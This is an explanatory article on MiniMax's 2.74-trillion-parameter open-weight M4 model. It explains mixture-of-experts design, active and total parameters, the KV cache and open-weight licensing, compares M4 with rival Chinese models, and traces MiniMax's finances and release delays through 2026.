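# MiniMax's 2.7-trillion-parameter open-weight model: the July 2026 reports and what followed

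## What do "2.7 trillion parameters" and "open-weight" mean?

MiniMax M4 is a large language model with 2.74 trillion parameters. Its developer, MiniMax, is a Chinese AI company founded in 2021 and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. In July 2026, Reuters reported that MiniMax was working on an open-weight model with 2.7 trillion parameters, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge, and The Standard of Hong Kong carried the story. MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026 through its own paid services and promised to publish the weights later. Both terms in the July description are easy to misread, because M4 uses only a small part of its parameters at any moment, and a company can publish a model's weights while forbidding businesses to use them.

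### Parameters, tokens and layers

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage company MinIO, estimates that English averages about 0.75 words per token. M4's context window (the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once) is a million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, or 3,000 pages at 250 words per page.

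The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to transform these lists, almost entirely by multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions, and they stay fixed when the model is used. The stored parameters are called the model's weights.

In M2, an earlier MiniMax model, nearly all the parameters are in its 62 layers. According to the company's paper, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens and a list of 3,072 numbers for each. The table that converts tokens into lists therefore holds about 615 million parameters, under 0.3% of M2's 229.9 billion. A token's list passes through the layers in order, and each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes the token on its own. After the last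 layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the text and runs the layers again to produce the next.

### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through all the parameters in every layer. M2 and M4 are mixtures of experts (MoE). In most of their layers, many smaller networks stand side by side in place of the single feed-forward network, and each token passes through only a few of them. These small networks are the experts. For each token, an MoE layer works like this:

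1. A router scores every expert. In the standard design, which *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sets out, the router is a grid of numbers with one row per expert. Multiplying the token's list by a row, and adding a constant, gives that expert's score. M2 has 256 experts in a layer, so its router needs fewer than 800,000 parameters there.
2. The layer keeps the highest-scoring experts, eight in M2's case.
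3. Only those experts run. The others do no work for this token.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight that depends on its score, and adds the results.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes the same procedure in one line:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here *h* is the token's list of numbers, *s(h)* the router's scores, *E<sub>i</sub>* an expert and *g<sub>i</sub>* its weight in the sum.

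The word "expert" is slightly misleading. The router chooses experts for each token, separately in every MoE layer, so the tokens in one answer about tax law pass through many combinations of experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any specialisation develops during training. The Reuters story suggests that the model has a dedicated legal expert, because it describes specialised subnetworks, a small fraction of which are active "per query", and links them to knowledge of legal codes and rare software bugs.

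The number and size of the experts can also affect a model's performance, even when the parameter counts stay the same. MiniMax trained two small models on 500 billion tokens each, both with 17.8 billion total parameters and 2 billion in use per token. One had 32 experts and used two at a time; the other had 128 smaller experts and used eight. There are 496 ways to pick two experts from 32, and about 1.4 trillion ways to pick eight from 128. The second model scored higher on a mathematics test (24.1 against 19.6) and a coding test (32.5 against 29.7). The two were nearly level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

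### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. The total count covers every parameter the model stores, and the active count covers only those it uses to process one token. The 2.7 trillion reported in July is the total count.

The active count covers more than the chosen experts, because every token also goes through the attention steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes as its example Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from the French company Mistral, with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. Each of its layers has eight experts and uses two. Let *e* be the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, and *s* the size of everything that all tokens share. Then *s* + 8*e* = 47 and *s* + 2*e* = 13, which makes *e* about 5.7 billion and *s* about 1.7 billion. (The guide's own split puts about 5 billion in attention, but then the active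 count would be 15.5 billion.)

MiniMax reports that 66 billion of M4's 2,740 billion parameters are active, or 2.4%. The share of experts in use is smaller. *MiniMax M4 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of M4's technical report, says that the router in a layer picks 4 of 384 experts for each text token, about 1%, and that the token also passes through one expert that all tokens share. The same subtraction as for Mixtral suggests that about 28 billion of the active parameters belong to the chosen experts and about 38 billion to parts that every token uses.

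An MoE model has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, but it computes with only the active ones for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model of 14 billion parameters with an MoE model that has 30 billion in total and about 3 billion active. The MoE model does less arithmetic per token but takes up more memory. It is also harder to train, because the router can collapse into sending nearly all tokens to a few experts.

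Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model performs about two operations per active parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives this rule. By this rule, M4 performs 132 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 5.5 trillion, some 42 times as many.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Operations per token |
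|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 26 billion |
| MiniMax M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% | 20 billion |
| MiniMax M4 | 2,740 billion | 66 billion | 2.4% | 132 billion |
| Dense model of M4's size | 2,740 billion | 2,740 billion | 100% | 5,480 billion |

These figures are for running a model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to change every parameter it used. Parameter counts also vary with what researchers include. Some leave out the vocabulary table, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) does for active parameters. In M2, the table is a negligible share of the total but equals about 6% of the active count.

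M4 does not necessarily perform as well as a dense model with 2.74 trillion parameters. The Hitchhiker's Guide reports that Mixtral matches Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta. If so, a 47-billion-parameter MoE can match a dense model about 50% larger while using as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter one. But this is a single comparison between models from different companies with different training data, so it cannot isolate the effect of the design. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds broad agreement that performance depends mainly on the total parameter count, the active count or both, but no agreement beyond that.

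### Attention, the KV cache and HBM

Two operations per parameter leaves out one cost, that of looking back over the text. Attention is how a model gives "bank" a different meaning in "river bank" and "bank account", to borrow the example in Modular's *How does LLM inference work*. For every token, the attention step computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, itself included, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then takes the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the output for token *t* is

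$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values and *d* is the length of a key. Since each token looks back at all the others before it, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. In a large dense model with lists of about 8,000 numbers per token, these comparisons overtake the rest of the arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens, by the estimate in How To Scale Your Model. M4 cuts the cost with sparse attention, which consults only a selected part of the earlier tokens.

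A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in the KV cache. The cache's size in bytes is two (for key and value) times the number of layers, times the number of keys per layer, times the length of each, times the bytes per number, times the number of tokens. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) calculates this for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 keys per layer, 128 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds 320 kilobytes. A text of 128,000 tokens takes about 40 gigabytes, and a million tokens takes more than 300, for a single user's request. With ordinary attention, the chip also has to read the whole cache again for every new token. If the model writes 32,000 tokens after a 128,000-token prompt, the chip reads about 1.5 million gigabytes in total.

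That traffic calls for very fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor on an AI chip and delivers between 1,000 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, but a chip has only 40 to 192 gigabytes of it, according to Li and colleagues. A solid-state drive holds thousands of gigabytes but delivers only a few per second. The reading in the last example would take about five minutes at 5,000 gigabytes a second, and more than three days from a drive at 5 gigabytes a second. The weights and the KV cache both have to fit in the same HBM. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out that a chip can load a weight once and use it for many users' tokens, but each user needs a separate cache. MiniMax names HBM capacity as one of the main limits on its work.

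The strain is worst with agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. Every step adds to the context, which can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. One task used to train M2 was to fix a bug so that the failing tests passed and the other tests kept passing.

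### Open weights, open source and API access

Most people who use a large model never have a copy of it. They send it text and get text back through an API, which is paid access to a model on someone else's computers. M4's foreign customers pay $0.80 per million tokens of input and $3.10 per million of output, according to Yicai's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Sending the model a 200-page book costs about five cents. Input that the provider can read from a cache costs $0.05 per million tokens, so rereading the book for a second question costs about a third of a cent.

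An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. MiniMax published M2 on Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights, with commands for starting the model on the user's own machine. Someone who runs a model this way can keep their questions and documents on that machine, train the model further on private data, study its internal workings, or rent it out to others. An API customer can do none of this without the provider's help, and the provider can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it. The developer cannot change or withdraw weights that have already been downloaded, so it also cannot stop someone from training away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

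Anyone who downloads a model must have the hardware to run it. The AI Bench, a small model-comparison site, estimates that M2.7, a later version of M2, needs at least 120 gigabytes of memory even after compression to four bits per parameter. M4 has twelve times as many parameters. Most users of a model that size would still go through an API, but open weights would let them choose among competing hosts.

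MiniMax's page for M2 calls the release "open source", and journalists often use the term just as loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, developers must release the training code as well as the weights, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must be free to use, study, change and share the result for any purpose. Weights alone are closer to a finished program than to its source code, because people can run and modify them but cannot see what went into them or recreate them from scratch.

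The licence decides what a downloader may lawfully do. Anyone can download MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7, but The AI Bench lists them under different licences. It lists M2.5, from February 2026, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. For M2.7, from March, it lists a licence that bans commercial use and requires users to credit MiniMax. MiniMax had published no licence for M4 when it launched the model.

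## What did the July 2026 reports say, and was the model the largest of its kind?

On 8 July 2026, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. Reuters then ran its own story and credited The Information with reporting the details first. The table draws on the Reuters text in The Standard and on The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*, which summarizes The Information's report.

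| | The Information | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two people familiar with the plans | One person with direct knowledge |
| Total parameters | 2.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Name | M3 Pro inside the company, possibly another at launch | None given |
| Release | As early as the third quarter | As early as the third quarter |
| Weights | MiniMax plans to release the model as open source | Open-weight |
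| Rank | Larger than any Chinese model on the market | Largest open-weight model from a Chinese firm, possibly the largest in the world |

MiniMax declined to comment. Reuters' source asked for anonymity because the information was not public, and also said that MiniMax would launch H3, a video-generation model, later in July.

Reuters's source may have been one of the two people who had talked to The Information, so the 2.7 trillion figure came from two or three people. Other outlets repeated the figure without adding sources. The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet* and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home)'s *消息称稀宇科技MiniMax计划推出参数规模2.7万亿新一代大模型* (2026) both relayed The Information's report.

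### What the reports left out

Neither report gave the model's architecture, active parameter count, training cost or benchmark results. Reuters described mixtures of experts as the general method behind trillion-parameter models, but did not say that MiniMax's new model used one.

The most serious omission from the July reports was the number of active parameters. MiniMax's flagship at the time was M3, whose weights it had published on 15 June. IT之家 reported that M3 had 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion (5.4%) were active. With the same share, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model would have about 145 billion active parameters and perform about 290 billion operations per token, more than twice as many as M4. The July figure was compatible with either active count, and with a dense model.

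It said more about memory. At four bits per parameter, 2.7 trillion parameters take up about 1,350 gigabytes however few of them are active.

To explain why companies build models this large, Reuters reported that unnamed analysts regard a trillion parameters as a critical threshold for systems that carry out many steps without human intervention, but it cited no study. The Decoder made the weaker claim that larger models tend to do better at complex reasoning and multistep instructions. If size merely tends to help, better training could make up for M3 having 428 billion parameters, but a threshold at a trillion would rule M3 out for long autonomous tasks. Even if the threshold is real, it doesn't justify 2.7 trillion parameters in particular, since Reuters also reported that several Chinese companies had already passed one trillion.

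### The stock market

The reports appeared a day before MiniMax's share lock-ups expired on 9 July. A lock-up bars existing shareholders from selling for a set period after a company lists, so many more shares can come onto the market when it ends. MiniMax had raised HK$4.8 billion in its Hong Kong listing in January and was planning a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Reuters. Neither report indicates that MiniMax arranged the disclosure, and the timing alone is no evidence that it did, although favourable news is useful to a company and its shareholders at such a time.

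On 4 December, the day after the finished model, M4, launched, MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48%, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). The rise cannot be attributed to the parameter count, because MiniMax also announced that M4 was the most intelligent model it had trained and that it had adapted M4 to run on Chinese chips. Caixin noted that investors had been worried about a shortage of computing power for Chinese models.

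### Kimi K3 overtakes the claim

When the reports came out, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Reuters reported that each had 1.6 trillion total parameters. A model with 2.7 trillion would be almost 70% larger, so the claim that it would be China's largest was correct relative to the models already on the market. But MiniMax's model was still only planned, and other companies were planning models too.

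Eight days later, on 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company called K3 the first open model of that size and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The next day, The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 was the largest open model in the world. At that point, the public could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services.

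Moonshot met its deadline for publishing K3's weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models gain access to earlier text, dates their publication to 26 July and calls K3 the largest open-weight release up to that time. iFeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it late on 27 July, Beijing time. So an open-weight model larger than the one MiniMax was planning was available within three weeks of the reports, and more than four months before M4 launched.

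The gap between the two models is small. Even the lowest number that rounds to 2.8 trillion is above M4's 2.74 trillion, and the dimensions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, allow a closer estimate:

1. K3 has 93 layers, of which 92 contain experts. Each of those 92 has 896 experts to choose from.
2. An expert of the usual gated design consists of three grids of numbers. In K3 each grid would measure 3,584 by 3,072, which makes about 33 million parameters per expert.
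3. All the experts together then hold about 2,723 billion parameters:

$$3 \times 3584 \times 3072 \times 896 \times 92 \approx 2.723 \times 10^{12}$$

4. The router picks 16 experts per layer for each token, and these add up to about 49 billion parameters. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so about 55 billion belong to parts that every token uses.
5. Adding those 55 billion to the experts gives a total of about 2,778 billion.

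On this estimate, K3 is larger than M4 by about 38 billion parameters, or 1.4%. That difference is too small to make K3 noticeably more capable or harder to store, but it is enough to rank K3 above M4 by size.

Google's Switch-C, a 2021 research model whose weights Google published, already had about 1.6 trillion total parameters, as many as V4-Pro. Moonshot AI wrote at K3's launch that Kimi models had set the upper limit on the size of open models for nine of the previous twelve months. According to iFeng, K3 is about three times the size of its predecessor K2.5, which puts K2.5 at roughly a trillion parameters. That is smaller than Switch-C, so Moonshot's statement holds only if Switch-C does not count.

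### The ranking in July and December

Alibaba previewed a rival model, Qwen3.8, in the same month. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company would soon release the model's weights. Alibaba launched the model at the start of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). A Korean summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), confirms that Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights and gives the active parameter count as 95 billion.

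Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. Such post-training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so K3.1 Pro should have the same 104 billion active parameters as K3. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights had been released.

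The table shows the field as of 6 December 2026, except for the rows marked "before the reports", which show it as of 8 July. Reuters gave only the totals for V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0. The entry for Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is based on an October report in The Next Web.

| Model | Public since | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Published in late July |
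| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By early November | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Published in early November |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Promised |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Published |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Before the reports | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
| LongCat-2.0 | Before the reports | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
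| Mistral Large 4 | By late October | 1 trillion | – | Published in late October |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 750 billion | – | Promised |
| MiniMax M3 | Before the reports (June) | 428 billion | 23 billion | Published in June |

The order is different for active parameters. M4 has the fewest of the five largest models, and K3 does nearly 60% more arithmetic per token than M4, not counting the comparisons in attention. Alibaba moved in the same direction as MiniMax between August and November, keeping the total at 2.4 trillion parameters but cutting the active count from 95 billion to 71 billion.

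Ranking models by size also ignores how many times a model uses its parameters for each token. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passes each token through the same group of layers several times, so it can do far more arithmetic than its 750 billion stored parameters suggest. A model that runs all its layers three times does about as much work per token as one with three times as many layers, but stores only a third of the parameters. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 performs like a model with two to three trillion parameters, but it backed this only with figures from a 30-billion-parameter model (송, 2026, *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*).

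### Closed models and unpublished weights

The claim "possibly the largest in the world" can be tested only if it means the largest open-weight model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, and outsiders cannot reliably work them out from an API's speed or price. Speed depends on the hardware and the number of active parameters, and price depends on those and on the profit the company wants. For example, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, nearly twice what MiniMax charges foreign customers for M4, even though M4 is larger.

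Performance isn't a reliable guide to parameter count either. Moonshot AI conceded at launch that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of the time. Those models might have more parameters than K3, or they might have fewer but be better trained.

Anyone can download K3 and count its parameters. Alibaba has disclosed the size of Qwen4-Max, but the model is closed, so nobody outside the company can check the figure. The same is true of MiniMax's figure of 2.74 trillion for M4 until the company publishes the weights, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

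The more basic objection to ranking M4 among open-weight models is that nobody can download it yet. Companies also change their release plans. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but kept its next-generation flagship closed, promising to release only the smaller Qwen4 models. The requirement that weights be available applies to Moonshot's K3 too. Moonshot announced K3 as the largest open-weight model on 16 July, but it took the record only when the weights came out ten or eleven days later.

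If MiniMax published M4 now, it would be the largest open-weight model from any company except Moonshot, but it might not hold that position for long. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December. At that size it would be larger than both K3 and M4, but Zhipu would also have to publish the weights for it to become the largest open-weight model.

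## How did MiniMax come to build a model this large, and why did it arrive late?

M4 has six times as many parameters as any language model MiniMax had released before. As recently as October 2025, the company was halving the size of its models and promoting the smaller ones as better suited to agents. At that time, most of its revenue still came from consumer apps rather than business customers.

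### Chat apps, video and a stock market listing

MiniMax's website dates the company's founding to early 2022, according to IT之家, while other accounts give 2021. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is still chief executive.

MiniMax's early business was mainly entertainment. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, let people chat with AI characters, and Hailuo generates short videos. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu)'s *腰斩的MiniMax，何时见底？* (2026), a June analysis of the company's finances, puts 2025 revenue from such products at 362 million yuan, or 67% of the total. The rest came from developers and companies that paid to use MiniMax's models. The chat apps had many users but earned little. 钛媒体 (TMTPost)'s *MiniMax最值钱的东西不在财报里* cites the listing prospectus for their gross margin of 4.7%, meaning over 95% of their revenue went on the direct costs of running them.

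MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026 at HK$165 a share. The shares closed that day at HK$345, according to 东方财富网 (East Money)'s *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026). Reuters reported proceeds of HK$4.8 billion, probably before costs, since Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) gives net proceeds of HK$4.596 billion.

By 18 March the shares had reached HK$1,330, eight times the listing price. That peak is weak evidence of what investors as a whole thought the company was worth, because by 虎嗅网's count only about 5% of the shares could be traded before the lock-up expired in July. The expiry was due to release another 46%.

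### Smaller models, then a much larger one

MiniMax released its first large open-weight language model, Text-01, in January 2025, with 456 billion total parameters and 45.9 billion active. M1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, followed in June 2025 at the same size. M2, released in October 2025, had half the total parameters and about a fifth of the active ones.

MiniMax presented M2's low active parameter count, about 10 billion, as its main advantage. Agents call the model at every step of a task, and the company argued on M2's download page that the low count made these steps faster and let customers run more agents at once on the same budget. MiniMax kept that size in its updates up to M2.7, in March 2026.

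| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 10.1% |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 10.1% |
| M2 to M2.7 | October 2025 to March 2026 | about 230 billion | about 10 billion | 4.3% |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |
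| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2,740 billion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

MiniMax reversed course much more sharply on total parameters than on active ones. M4 stores six times as many parameters as Text-01 but uses only 44% more of them per token, and its active share is the lowest of any model in the table. MiniMax's case for M2 was about active parameters, not the total, so the company did not entirely abandon it with M4. Still, M4's 66 billion active parameters are more than MiniMax would have called small in 2025, and the model does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per token as M2.

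The growth began with M3. MiniMax announced it on 1 June as the first open-weight model to combine frontier-level coding, a million-token context window, and image and video input. A new sparse attention design, MSA, made the long context practical. MiniMax's shares fell 15.7% that day. Twelve days later Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook M3, according to 虎嗅网's *MiniMax市值五个月蒸发76%* (2026). The article also describes M3 as an order of magnitude smaller than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4, but this exaggerates the gap with V4, since V4-Pro is less than four times the size of M3.

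MiniMax made matters worse with its pricing. When it launched M3, it also switched its coding subscription from per-request to per-token charges, which users saw as a price rise. Two weeks later, on 15 June, it permanently halved M3's API price, according to 钛媒体. At an event for partners on 6 December, Yan called MiniMax's work on M3 "very bad", as reported in *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* (陈, 2026).

The Information reported MiniMax's plan to jump to 2.7 trillion parameters eight days before Kimi K3 appeared with 2.8 trillion, so the timing does not fit a reply to K3. It fits a reaction to M3's reception only loosely, because the report came barely five weeks after M3's launch. Developers choose a model's size early, so MiniMax may well have settled on 2.7 trillion before it knew how M3 would fare.

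A likelier explanation is that business customers had become more important to MiniMax, with their share of revenue rising from 30% in the first half of 2025 to 63% a year later. On a results call on 26 August, MiniMax's managers argued that the model is itself the product, because these customers choose a supplier by how well its model works and how much it costs. Several Chinese rivals already offered models with over a trillion parameters. The managers also said they wanted to push scaling to its limit at every stage of training, because they believed that more parameters, data and computation still improve performance.

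### The August results call

Until that call, every public statement about the 2.7-trillion-parameter model traced back to unnamed people. On the call, MiniMax called the model M3 Pro, which The Information had reported as an internal name, and said it expected the model to have about 3 trillion parameters, according to 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily)'s *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026).

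钛媒体 reported a looser timetable than the one in the July reports. It said MiniMax planned to release M3.1, M3 Pro and the video model H3.1 over the following half-year, which ran to the end of February 2027. The earliest date in the July reports was the third quarter, which had five weeks left.

MiniMax also reported revenue of US$117 million for the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and its annualised revenue had reached US$800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its current rate. Companies in the industry usually calculate it by multiplying a month's revenue by 12, but 虎嗅网 reports that MiniMax multiplies a single week's by 52. On that basis, the August figure implies revenue of about US$15.4 million in one week, compared with a weekly average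 of US$4.5 million in the first half. One unusually busy week could therefore inflate the annualised figure considerably.

There is still some reason to believe in the growth. Second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, which works out at about US$75 million, or US$300 million a year. This agrees with the annualised figure of roughly US$300 million that 钛媒体 gives for April. Sales would then have risen about 2.6-fold by August, which is fast but not implausible for a company whose customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January.

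MiniMax was losing money throughout. Its adjusted net loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay and listing costs, more than doubled to US$293 million. Research and development cost US$297 million, two and a half times revenue. Gross margin fell from 33.5% to 17.8% in a year, partly because of the price cut on M3. At that rate, the net proceeds of the January listing, about US$590 million, would cover roughly a year of adjusted losses, and MiniMax had not yet finished its most expensive model. This helps explain its plan for a second listing in Shanghai.

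### More than four months without a new text model

On 31 July, MiniMax released H3, its first open-weight model for generating video and other media, as 钛媒体's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线* reported. Users downloaded H3 more than 24 million times in just over three weeks. But MiniMax released no new text model between M3 on 1 June and M3.1 Flash on 19 October. During those 20 weeks, Moonshot and Alibaba both released models with more than two trillion parameters.

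M3.1 Flash was the same size as M3, not the large model investors were waiting for, and its selling point was price. MiniMax published the weights on 23 October, four days after it opened the service, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) gives the new prices as 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens, and reports MiniMax's claim that the overall cost of use fell by 70%. For prompts under 512,000 tokens, the list prices of ordinary input and output fell by only 52%. Prices fell by 76% for cached input and for ordinary input and output on longer prompts. The 70% figure is therefore realistic for agents, which reread the same context at every step, but too high for someone who sends short, new questions.

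MiniMax's shares touched a record low of HK$168.3 on 20 October. Two days later they closed at HK$160.7, below the listing price for the first time and 88% below the March peak. Caixin attributed the fall to the long time MiniMax had gone without releasing a highly capable model and to a global fall in technology shares. iFeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) also cited price competition, high costs and disappointment with M3.1 Flash.

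The wider market decline explains much of MiniMax's fall that day. During the morning, 东方财富网 reported MiniMax down 6% and the Hang Seng Tech Index down more than 4%. The market decline less easily explains why the company lost seven-eighths of its value in seven months, although the large number of shares that became tradable after July may have contributed.

### Is M4 the model that MiniMax called M3 Pro?

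Almost certainly, but this is an inference. MiniMax does not appear to have said that M3 Pro became M4.

Size is the most obvious link between M4 and the model in the July reports. The reports gave 2.7 trillion parameters, and M4 has 2.74 trillion. The "about 3 trillion" from the August call looks like the same number rounded. If MiniMax had enlarged the design over the summer, M4 should be further from the July figure.

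MiniMax also said in August that M3 Pro would use a second version of its sparse attention, MSA 2.0, and would get more reinforcement learning. Both details match M4. China Fund News (中国基金报) reported in *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) that M4 uses MSA2 in all 68 of its attention layers, and that its reinforcement learning used 20% as much computing power as its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. No separate model called M3 Pro has appeared, and The Information had warned in July that the name might change at launch.

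The evidence does not rule out that MiniMax abandoned one training run and started another with a nearly identical design. M4 would then be M3 Pro's successor rather than the same model renamed. Nothing public points to this, but it would also explain part of the delay.

### Why did it miss the third quarter?

MiniMax does not appear to have given a reason for the timing, and it had never publicly promised a third-quarter release. That date came from unnamed sources who said "as early as", so they were describing the best case. M4 launched 64 days after the quarter ended, but it was not late by MiniMax's public timetable, because it came well within the half-year the company had allowed itself in August.

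Yan's public explanations have been about why M3 was weak. On the August call, Yan admitted to poor judgement and execution, and to inadequate tools for evaluating models. MiniMax said it had since rebuilt its model development systems. In December, Yan added that only one department had worked on language models at the time of M3, and that the whole company now did. The reorganisation seems to have begun by 10 July, when, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻, Yan gave up a salary and pledged a 4% stake for staff incentives and a 1% stake for open-source development.

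This rebuilding is the best-supported explanation for the delay. 钛媒体 reports that M3.1's first purpose was to get the new infrastructure working, and lists M3.1 ahead of M3 Pro in the release plan. If MiniMax needed to prove its systems on the smaller model first, M3 Pro could not come out in the third quarter, because M3.1 Flash came out only in October. M4 followed 45 days later.

One statement from the same call counts against this. According to 金融界's *MiniMax 7月Token消耗量飙至年初20倍 8月ARR冲破8亿美元* (2026), MiniMax said that its infrastructure could already support its largest training runs and that its effective training time was 97%. This is the share of a run spent training rather than lost to crashes and restarts, so a high value means the machines were running reliably. It doesn't show whether the evaluation tools Yan had complained about were ready.

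A shortage of computing power is the explanation that best fits investors' fears. MiniMax had to serve a fast-growing number of customers with chips it could otherwise have used for training. 钛媒体 reports that it moved capacity to evaluation and algorithm tests at night, when fewer requests came in, which it would have had less reason to do if it had chips to spare.

MiniMax itself was more confident, telling investors that its existing and planned computing power could support text models of 3 trillion parameters, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). But that total included planned capacity, and chips due to arrive in the autumn would not have helped a model due in September. Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports Yan as saying that text models got about four times as many training resources as video.

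Training may have taken longer than the July sources expected. In late August, MiniMax described M3 Pro's expanded reinforcement learning as still to come. That stage follows pretraining, and developers can extend it for as long as the model keeps improving.

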